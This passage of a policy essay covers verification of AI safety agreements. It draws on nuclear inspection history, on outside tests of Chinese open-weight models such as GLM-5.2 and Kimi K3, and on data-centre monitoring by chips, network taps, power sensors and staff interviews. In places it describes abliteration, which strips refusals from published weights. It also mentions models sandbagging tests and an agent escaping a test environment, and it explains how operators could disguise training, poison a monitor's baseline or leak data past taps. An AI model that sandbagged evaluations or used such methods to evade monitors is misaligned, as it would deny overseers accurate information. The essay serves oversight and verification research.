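Of the three cases, the Soviet one most resembles a skipped AI test. Nobody abroad could inspect the work, and evidence of what people had done inside their own laboratories was the hardest to obtain. It came only from defectors with direct knowledge, about 15 years after the treaty took effect.

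### Foreign intelligence and the power to refuse

Arms control has long relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote monitoring tools. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. In 1983, American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the breach until 1989.

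Satellites work well for spotting radars and missile silos, which are large and stand in the open. Inspectors need satellites to find suspicious sites and informants to explain what happens inside, but the inspected state can use either kind of help as a reason to refuse inspections. North Korea accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of joining a hostile plot. Such complaints sometimes have a basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

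Iran now makes a similar objection. It has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the attack it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran protested about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, demanded confidentiality, and said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States threatened further attacks.

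The IAEA does not know the exact location of one Iranian enrichment plant, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Western governments told the IAEA's board the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium for a year and a half. Commercial satellite images showed vehicles near a tunnel where Iran stored enriched material, according to Newsday, but images cannot show whether the material is still there.

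Finding a breach does little if nobody can make the state stop. If cheating is worth 10 to a government and the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty must exceed 11 to deter it. In 1993, the Security Council imposed no penalty on North Korea for its breach. Iraq gave up its programme under military defeat, sanctions and years of inspections. When its leaders wanted better relations with the West, the Soviet Union admitted some of its violations. China closed its illegal CFC-11 plants soon after their exposure, but no national champion depended on them.

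### China's nuclear regulator

China's civil nuclear industry seems to offer a more hopeful example. In one description, drawn from the energy researcher Philip Andrews-Speed (2020), its regulator is competent and open to international inspection but not independent, though each of these claims needs checking.

China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, is not independent, because it belongs to the environment ministry. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which deals with the IAEA, comes under the industry ministry, whose job includes promoting the industry.

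There is good evidence that China manages nuclear safety competently. It runs more than 50 power reactors and has had no publicly known serious accident. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the Chinese government stopped approving new reactors for more than a year while it checked the existing ones. The state could hide a minor fault, but a large release of radiation would set off detectors abroad, as Chernobyl did in Sweden in 1986. China's clean nuclear record is therefore stronger evidence of safety than an absence of reported AI incidents would be.

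A 2021 fault at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong shows how limited public openness can be. Radioactive gas had built up in one reactor's cooling system, and the outside world learned of it when CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that had helped build the plant, had asked the US government for permission to provide technical help. Two days later, the Chinese regulator disclosed that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and said that no radiation had leaked. The operator shut the reactor down about six weeks afterwards. The regulator may well have managed the fault properly, but it disclosed the damage only after the CNN report.

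International nuclear inspection in China is limited. The NPT recognises China as a nuclear-armed state, so China doesn't have to accept safeguards. It offers a list of civil plants, and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. The inspectors track nuclear material there, but they do not examine the weapons programme or check reactor safety. Foreign experts review reactor safety separately when China invites them. China also stopped publishing its annual civil plutonium stock after the figure for the end of 2016.

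The description "competent without being independent" is therefore better supported than "open to international inspection". The nuclear industry also has advantages that AI developers lack. A few state-owned companies run the reactors, foreign suppliers brought established safety methods, and everyone from the plant manager to the Politburo fears an accident that nobody could hide. An AI regulator could copy the resident inspectors and the foreign reviews, but it could not count on the same fear if officials believed that skipping a test would have no visible consequences.

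### Uranium, chips and copied files

Material accounting works for uranium because if someone steals 10 kg, the store is 10 kg short. A trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it and leave the original intact. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Weighing and seals would not show how many copies exist.

Chips are more like uranium, since inspectors can count them and a few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on this. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, require approval above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Running at a third of full speed, 16 H100s would take about three weeks to reach 10^22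 operations and nearly six years to reach 10^24.

But the comparison weakens once inspectors have found the chips. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so its presence alone is suspicious, while chips have so many ordinary uses that finding them does not prove a violation. Researchers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb does not shrink every year. Scher and colleagues accept that counting chips cannot reveal forbidden research, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers for that.

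In these respects, AI is closer to biology. A laboratory can regrow a weapon from one vial, much as a company can copy a model. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and the difference is often what the staff intend. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies would also object that inspecting their models could expose secrets.

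Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA designed a way to inspect weapons material without exposing secrets. A machine would measure a sealed object and reveal only whether it passed. According to Kelley, the designers declared the programme a success, but nobody ever used it, and the risk of leaking weapon designs to inspectors from other countries remained too high. Proposals to inspect AI data centres face a similar problem, because inspectors must see enough to reach a verdict but not so much that the host refuses the inspection.

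Some warnings from nuclear inspections also apply where there is no nuclear material to track. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will probably miss undeclared ones. If they lose access for a year and a half, as in Iran, later visits may never establish what happened in the meantime. Even an honest state can take a long time to clear. South Africa dismantled its bombs, invited the IAEA in from 1993 and granted every request, with two agreed exceptions, but the agency did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010. An AI company trying to prove it had never run a hidden training project would also have to prove a negative, but without nuclear material that inspectors could measure.

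## Testing released Chinese models from outside the government

A government that bars inspectors still cannot stop foreigners from testing an open-weight model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and ask it anything. The company does not see the test and cannot substitute a version that behaves better. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models, so uninvited testers can examine those models more closely than American ones whose weights are secret.

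### An American test of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A month later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up, because a badly configured model can look weaker, and so safer, than it is.

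One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for an attack without openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not accuracy, so it cannot show whether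 GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards. It had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private questions are a better check on such claims.

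Tests from abroad can also show the effects of Chinese censorship. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Testing it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### Do testers with different interests agree?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its work on foreign models serves an American plan to stay ahead in AI. Its 2025 study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the Chinese models much easier to hijack and jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. American officials have since suggested limiting the use of Chinese models, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* describes, and poor test results would support their case.

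Other testers provide a check. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network to attack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model with the closed models that performed about as well. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Its figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, comes from EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

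| Model | Tester | Abilities tested | Months behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek | Overall | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI | Combined results | About 4 |

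The developer's figure for V4 Pro is the most flattering and CAISI's is the least, as one might expect. The two governments' results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability are close. Those results are not fully independent, because the institutes work together, but CAISI also reported results in the model's favour. For example, every publicly known hijacking attack it tried on GLM-5.2 failed.

Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for its own Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview dates from April, four months before GLM-5.3, so this fits CAISI's estimate. Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's and might gain if free alternatives looked dangerous. But the benchmark and GLM-5.3's weights are public, so outsiders can repeat the GLM-5.3 half of the comparison, though not CAISI's private tests.

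The two governments also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The attack on the simulated network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

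The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to break into the simulated network. That network had no defenders and included a deliberate route in, so even reliable success there would not mean that the model could break into a well-protected company.

### Testers inside China

Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It tests models itself and publishes the results under its own name, so it is perhaps the closest thing China has to an independent watchdog for dangerous AI. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, the newsletter reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

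Concordia had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, and new tests can move an index even when the models stay the same. But British and American testers saw hacking ability rise quickly over the same summer, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

The authorities seem comfortable with this work. *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper covered the platform after its launch in 2025, and Concordia presented the new version at the Shanghai conference that President Xi opened. But like the experts in CnAISDA, Concordia would risk its good relations with the authorities if it reported that the CAC had knowingly approved a dangerous model. If officials suppressed such a report, a foreign group could still run similar tests on any model with public weights.

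The think tank CAICT has less freedom because it belongs to the industry ministry. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. When testers with no expertise asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated malicious prompts.

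These are serious findings for a state body to publish about its country's best-known developers. But because CAICT usually withholds the models' names, a company choosing a coding model cannot tell which ones to avoid. A foreign tester would have to test all 15 to find out.

The state also influences which topics get tested. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, noted in his newsletter ChinAI that CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update a year later reported only on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. CAICT's 2025 safety report had four authors, who came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report acknowledged that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign ones look more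 at extreme risks.

CAICT's first results under the wider 2026 benchmark covered AI agents that run on users' own devices. According to AI Safety in China, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

Chinese academics publish more openly. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, a hacking test with several linked computers and real defences, and tested seven advanced models on it in 2025. Some solved simple tasks, but none got past a web application firewall, a common filter that blocks suspicious traffic. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack on a network without such defences, so the two results do not conflict. Both will probably be out of date soon.

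### Questions the weights cannot answer

A dangerous model is only indirect evidence that its developer skipped a test. Suppose half of all developers skip their biological-weapons test, and outside testers later find serious problems in 60% of models from developers who skipped it and 20% of models from developers who ran it. Finding serious problems in a model then raises the chance that its developer skipped the test from 50% to 75%, while finding none lowers it only to 33%. A regulator could reasonably open an investigation when testers find serious problems.

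Outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct the training either. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might have been illegally distilled from American models, meaning that Z.ai trained it on those models' output. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. American officials similarly accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the timing made Fable 5 an unlikely source. Settling such disputes would require evidence from the company or from the computers that did the training.

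Outsiders cannot test models that developers keep for their own use. These may be the most capable models, and an agent that escaped from a company's test environment, as OpenAI's did, might never have been released.

Even for published models, a reassuring test score can be misleading. UK AISI believes its set-up slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Testers would underestimate a model further if it deliberately underperformed, which TC260 lists as a risk.

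Safeguard tests are also less informative when a model's weights are public, because someone with the weights can find the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and remove it, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, so its results show how easy misuse is for someone who only types prompts. Testing what the model can do once it no longer refuses would be more useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker with some technical skill.

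### Scrutiny that comes after release

Publishing a model's weights allows CAISI to test it but also allows criminals to download it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that developers of open-weight models permanently lose these options on release. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 came a month after the model's release, so they could not have prevented it even if they had been worse.

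A released model can also become more dangerous later if someone trains it further. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and all the new model's gains came from further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). That took Z.ai two months, plus expertise and computing power that most people lack. But a well-funded group could also have trained the public weights further, and a test of GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured the resulting model's abilities.

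Open models have benefits besides allowing outside scrutiny. They are cheap, nobody can change or withdraw them while a customer depends on them, and safety researchers can study their inner workings. They can also help defend against cyberattacks. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described a company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines during an attack. The company did in hours what would normally take days, while keeping all its sensitive data in-house.

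It would be safer to give the weights to several testing institutes first and publish them only if the results were acceptable. This would keep the option of stopping a release, but the institutes would again depend on the developer's consent, and a government could forbid the developer to share the weights with foreigners. Outsiders can test without anyone's permission only because the company has already published the weights.

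Once open models can reliably break into defended networks, I would give the danger of their hacking ability more weight than the value of scrutiny.

### Delays and export controls in 2026

Z.ai took a step towards testing before publication with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. Concordia's Gabriel Wagner knew of no Chinese developer that had previously delayed a release on safety grounds. Z.ai released the weights on schedule. Two weeks gives defenders some time to prepare, but CAISI took twice as long to publish on GLM-5.2.

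China's commerce and science ministries then proposed their own limits, publishing draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that technology already public would be exempt and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers immediately.

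The authorities do not seem to want to end open releases. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* explains that open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop open releases if it chose.

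If the final rules follow the draft, the models with the strongest hacking abilities, which foreign testers most need to examine, will be the most likely to stay in China. Foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the ministry does not count remote access as an export. But a company that runs a model can see a tester's prompts, block the account, or add filters that hide what the model would do without them.

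The controls could still improve safety. Officials cannot enforce a ban on exporting models that write malicious code unless they know which models can do it. If they required test results before licensing a release, China would have a binding check on one dangerous capability before the weights became public.

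## Checking AI data centres with chips, sensors and people

Outsiders who test published models can't see how the developers trained them or what else the developers have built. To find out, an inspector would need to enter the data centre or install instruments there. Researchers have been working out how to do this, usually with an agreement between the United States and China in mind.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed accounts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. It draws on 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security and AI policy.

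### What the inspector has to establish

Under their scheme, anyone who runs AI chips on a large scale would declare which chips they own and what they use them for. Large scale means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so small users would be left alone. The inspector would then check four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
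- The declared chips did no other large job on the side.
- Nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If an inspector caught 90% of false declarations but only 10% of hidden chip collections, a sensible cheat would hide the chips, and the whole scheme would be about 10% effective.

Meters in a large data centre would not show whether the company had skipped the biological-weapons test, because putting a few thousand questions to a finished model takes only a handful of chips for a short time. But an inspector with access to the declared model could run the test without relying on the company's report. The other checks would then have to show that the company had declared all its models, and that the one it submitted was the one it released.

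Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking. Each could in theory cover all four points, so using several gives the inspector a backup if one fails.

| Layer | What it offers | Whom or what the inspector must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The chip's designer, its manufacturer and everyone who has handled it since | Some versions on sale, with a poor security record |
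| Network taps | A record of data moving between chips or leaving the site | The taps, and the guards who make sure data has no other way out | Designs |
| Analogue sensors | Readings of power use and other physical signs | The sensors, and the computers that analyse the readings | Laboratory tests, mostly on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The state's promise not to punish them | Established in other fields |
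| Interviews with staff | Admissions, or stories that don't match | The operator's list of who works there, and the staff's freedom to talk | Established in other fields |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | The agencies that collect it | Already in use |

The main difficulty is that the layers closest to ready are the easiest for a closed state to suppress. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation because they depend on no new technology. But a state that controls the police, the courts and the press can frighten engineers into silence. Technical layers such as power meters avoid this problem, but they are not yet secure enough to rely on.

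An inspector cannot tell whether an engineer who says nothing is frightened or has nothing to report. But if an operator refuses to hand over a record it agreed to keep, the inspector at least knows that something is wrong.

### Asking the chips

AI chips already have some useful security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed area of the chip, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running.

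These features could solve the secrecy problem that the designers of warhead inspections could not. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the inspector sends encrypted test questions. Both sides have examined the testing program beforehand, and the chip unlocks the data only for that program. The chip then returns a signed pass or fail. The developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train on them, and the inspector doesn't see the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

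Checking a long training run this way is harder, because a large model doesn't fit in an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model further and want proof that it did the work. The job is divided into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The company keeps the numbers at each block's edges and gives the customer digital fingerprints of them, so it cannot alter them later. The customer then picks blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates only those.

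Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating. If the company faked 1% of the blocks, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If it faked one block in 10,000, the same number of checks would have only a 3% chance.

The method works only if nobody can break into the enclave. Jin and colleagues do not study such attacks, which are the main worry for an inspector facing a state. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every dedicated security module it had obtained.

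A data centre's operator has the chips and can take them apart. If the designer or manufacturer helps the operator, the chips may have a weakness built in from the start. Washington would have reason to suspect this of Huawei's chips, as would Beijing of Nvidia's. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should accept chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than wait for chips that nobody can tamper with. That is sensible, but it only works if inspectors can visit often enough to check the chips.

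A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that shows a computer carried out a particular calculation correctly, without revealing the private data it used. Checking the proof does not require trusting the chip. A developer could use one to prove that the answers on a safety test came from the declared model, which would rule out invented results.

Checking such a proof takes seconds, but producing it can be very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. At that rate, a model with 700 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.2's base, would need more than 13 hours. Proving one step of a light form of further training takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The time needed to prove a model's answers may be falling fast, since the paper also lists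 a company's figure of 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip.

Even a perfect proof covers only the calculations the operator chooses to prove. It says nothing about the chips in the next room.

### Recording what leaves the building

Network taps record the data that chips exchange. If the operator says a group of chips is answering customers' questions, the traffic between them should match that use rather than training. Tapping every connection would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues point out that some of the connecting hardware is proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it.

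A cruder method is to limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. The inspector would need to see the wiring but would not need to see the operator's code.

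How much this prevents depends on the limit in the agreement. At a third of full speed, 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 74 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but about nine months to reach 10^24, the limit in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken the method.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design in June 2026 for recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. It works like this:

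1. A device sits on every link between the AI chips and the outside world. It overwrites the technical fields of each message and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide signals in either. The random numbers it needs come from both sides jointly, so neither side can choose them.
2. The device computes fingerprints of the messages' contents and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector.
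3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of the same light. The operator can therefore see that nothing except fingerprints is going to the inspector.
4. The operator stores the original data. Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared calculation to see whether it gives the same result.

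If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how much traffic there was. The design also avoids the problem of untrusted chip makers, because there is no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side trusts its own processors and can watch what the other side's are sending.

But the fingerprints are of little use if data can leave the building another way. Somebody would have to guard against hidden cables, radio transmitters and technicians smuggling out drives, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that to others.

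Some information can also escape through the tapped link. A model's answers can differ slightly when a computer repeats a calculation, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches. By one estimate, an operator with 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, use that tolerance to smuggle out a terabyte, the size of a large model, in under three days. More exact repetition would reduce the leak, and some developers can already make their models' calculations repeat exactly under fixed conditions.

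A secret job whose useful result is short would be harder to stop. The answer to a design question, for example, might fit in a few words. The device works only by catching results on their way out, and does nothing to prevent the calculation.

Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

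### Watching the power supply

Sensors can detect training from a chip's power use without reading any data. A chip that is training a model repeatedly works through examples, calculates how to adjust the model, and updates the parameters. A chip that is only answering questions skips the last two steps, so its power use follows a different pattern. The update is especially easy to recognise.

Three experiments in 2026 tested whether an inspector could use that pattern. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They used 1,404 recorded runs to teach a program to recognise training, then spent five rounds alternately devising ways to disguise training and improving the detector.

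Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, five seconds at a time, then added four disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of chip and probe but a different approach, so the results in the table are not directly comparable.

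| Experiment | Chips | Main result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine Nvidia types, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | One Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy in telling training, answering and non-AI work apart | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson, November | One Nvidia H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of hidden training flagged | Left out the disguise that was hardest in the earlier two |

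The detector's high scores in the first two experiments fell on certain disguises that were new to it. A real operator would look for disguises like these. But the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

The experiments also differ in what the inspector must trust. Rahman and Tajdari's readings pass through software that the data centre's operator controls, so the operator could replace them with a recording of innocent work. Their method therefore needs chips that protect the readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would belong to the inspector, but somebody has to attach and guard it.

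#### Learning what the declared work looks like

Kimpson trained the detector only on the declared work, to flag anything else. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, all with one small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours over several days and kept one day's recordings for the test.

That day's recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among the declared work, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest declared work.

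An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing sets it off as easily as forbidden training does, so an inspector would have to ask for an explanation each time, as nuclear inspectors do when they find a discrepancy in their measurements.

The monitor's weak point is its baseline, the recording of normal work. If the inspector leaves out one kind of declared work, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work. When the baseline covered only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A monitor in this state is useless, but the inspector will notice the problem from the alarms.

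If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the baseline, the monitor can fail without warning. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training in the baseline made the monitor miss hidden training later, while raising no alarms on honest work. Such tampering would distort the monitor's readings, as cotton did in Xi'an's air samplers. A lack of alarms therefore proves nothing unless the inspector has checked that the monitor still works.

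Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the baseline recording and make it over several sessions, because a monitor using a single-session baseline wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. These tests have to resemble well-hidden training, because a compromised monitor may still catch an obvious case.

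#### From one chip to a whole site

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step, so the inspector could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands that occur together, though nobody has tried this on a real cluster.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham have simulated larger sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that measures a whole site's power and is outside the operator's control. The simulated meter could detect training in which the chips work in step, and hiding that training was expensive. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computing of any kind an operator could hide at a given power reading. According to Kimpson, the limit on hidden computing is much tighter if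 the inspector can rerun the declared work.

Even a small uncertainty matters at that scale, much as it does in a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium. If an inspector can account for a 100,000-chip site only to within 5%, then 5,000 chips could be doing something else. If those chips were H100s running at a third of full speed, they would need almost two years to reach 10^26 operations but only a week to reach 10^24. Power readings could therefore help enforce a high limit on training compute much better than a low one.

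Inspectors also usually need to know more than whether chips are being used for training or other work. Baker and colleagues treat this check as a supplement because it can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

### Asking the staff

People know things that sensors can't measure, and a large AI project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants may also know about a secret data centre. Cheating on the technical checks requires accomplices too, and they could report it, so a good whistleblower programme makes cheating harder.

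A state can respond by letting fewer people know about a forbidden training run and watching them more closely. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the state picks ten loyal people and watches them so closely that each has a 0.2% chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 2%.

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective and note their strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The history of weapons inspections gives some support to both views. Defectors supplied the best information about the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes, but only after years of secret work on the weapons.

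#### Ways around surveillance

Ordinary secure communication would not protect an engineer in a closed state. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing hide the content or the sender from somebody watching the network, but they don't help if a camera is pointing at the screen or the police have tampered with the computer.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose in-person meetings in a building that the inspectors secure, which could be an ordinary office near the company. The agreement would require the operator to send its relevant employees there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a person with something to report would not stand out.

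Many employees would not know that anything was wrong. An engineer, for example, may have worked on a model without knowing that the company left it out of its declaration. So the inspector would let each employee read the parts of the declaration about their own work on a secure computer. Representatives of both sides would guard the computer, but neither side could see the screen. The engineer could then point out the missing model.

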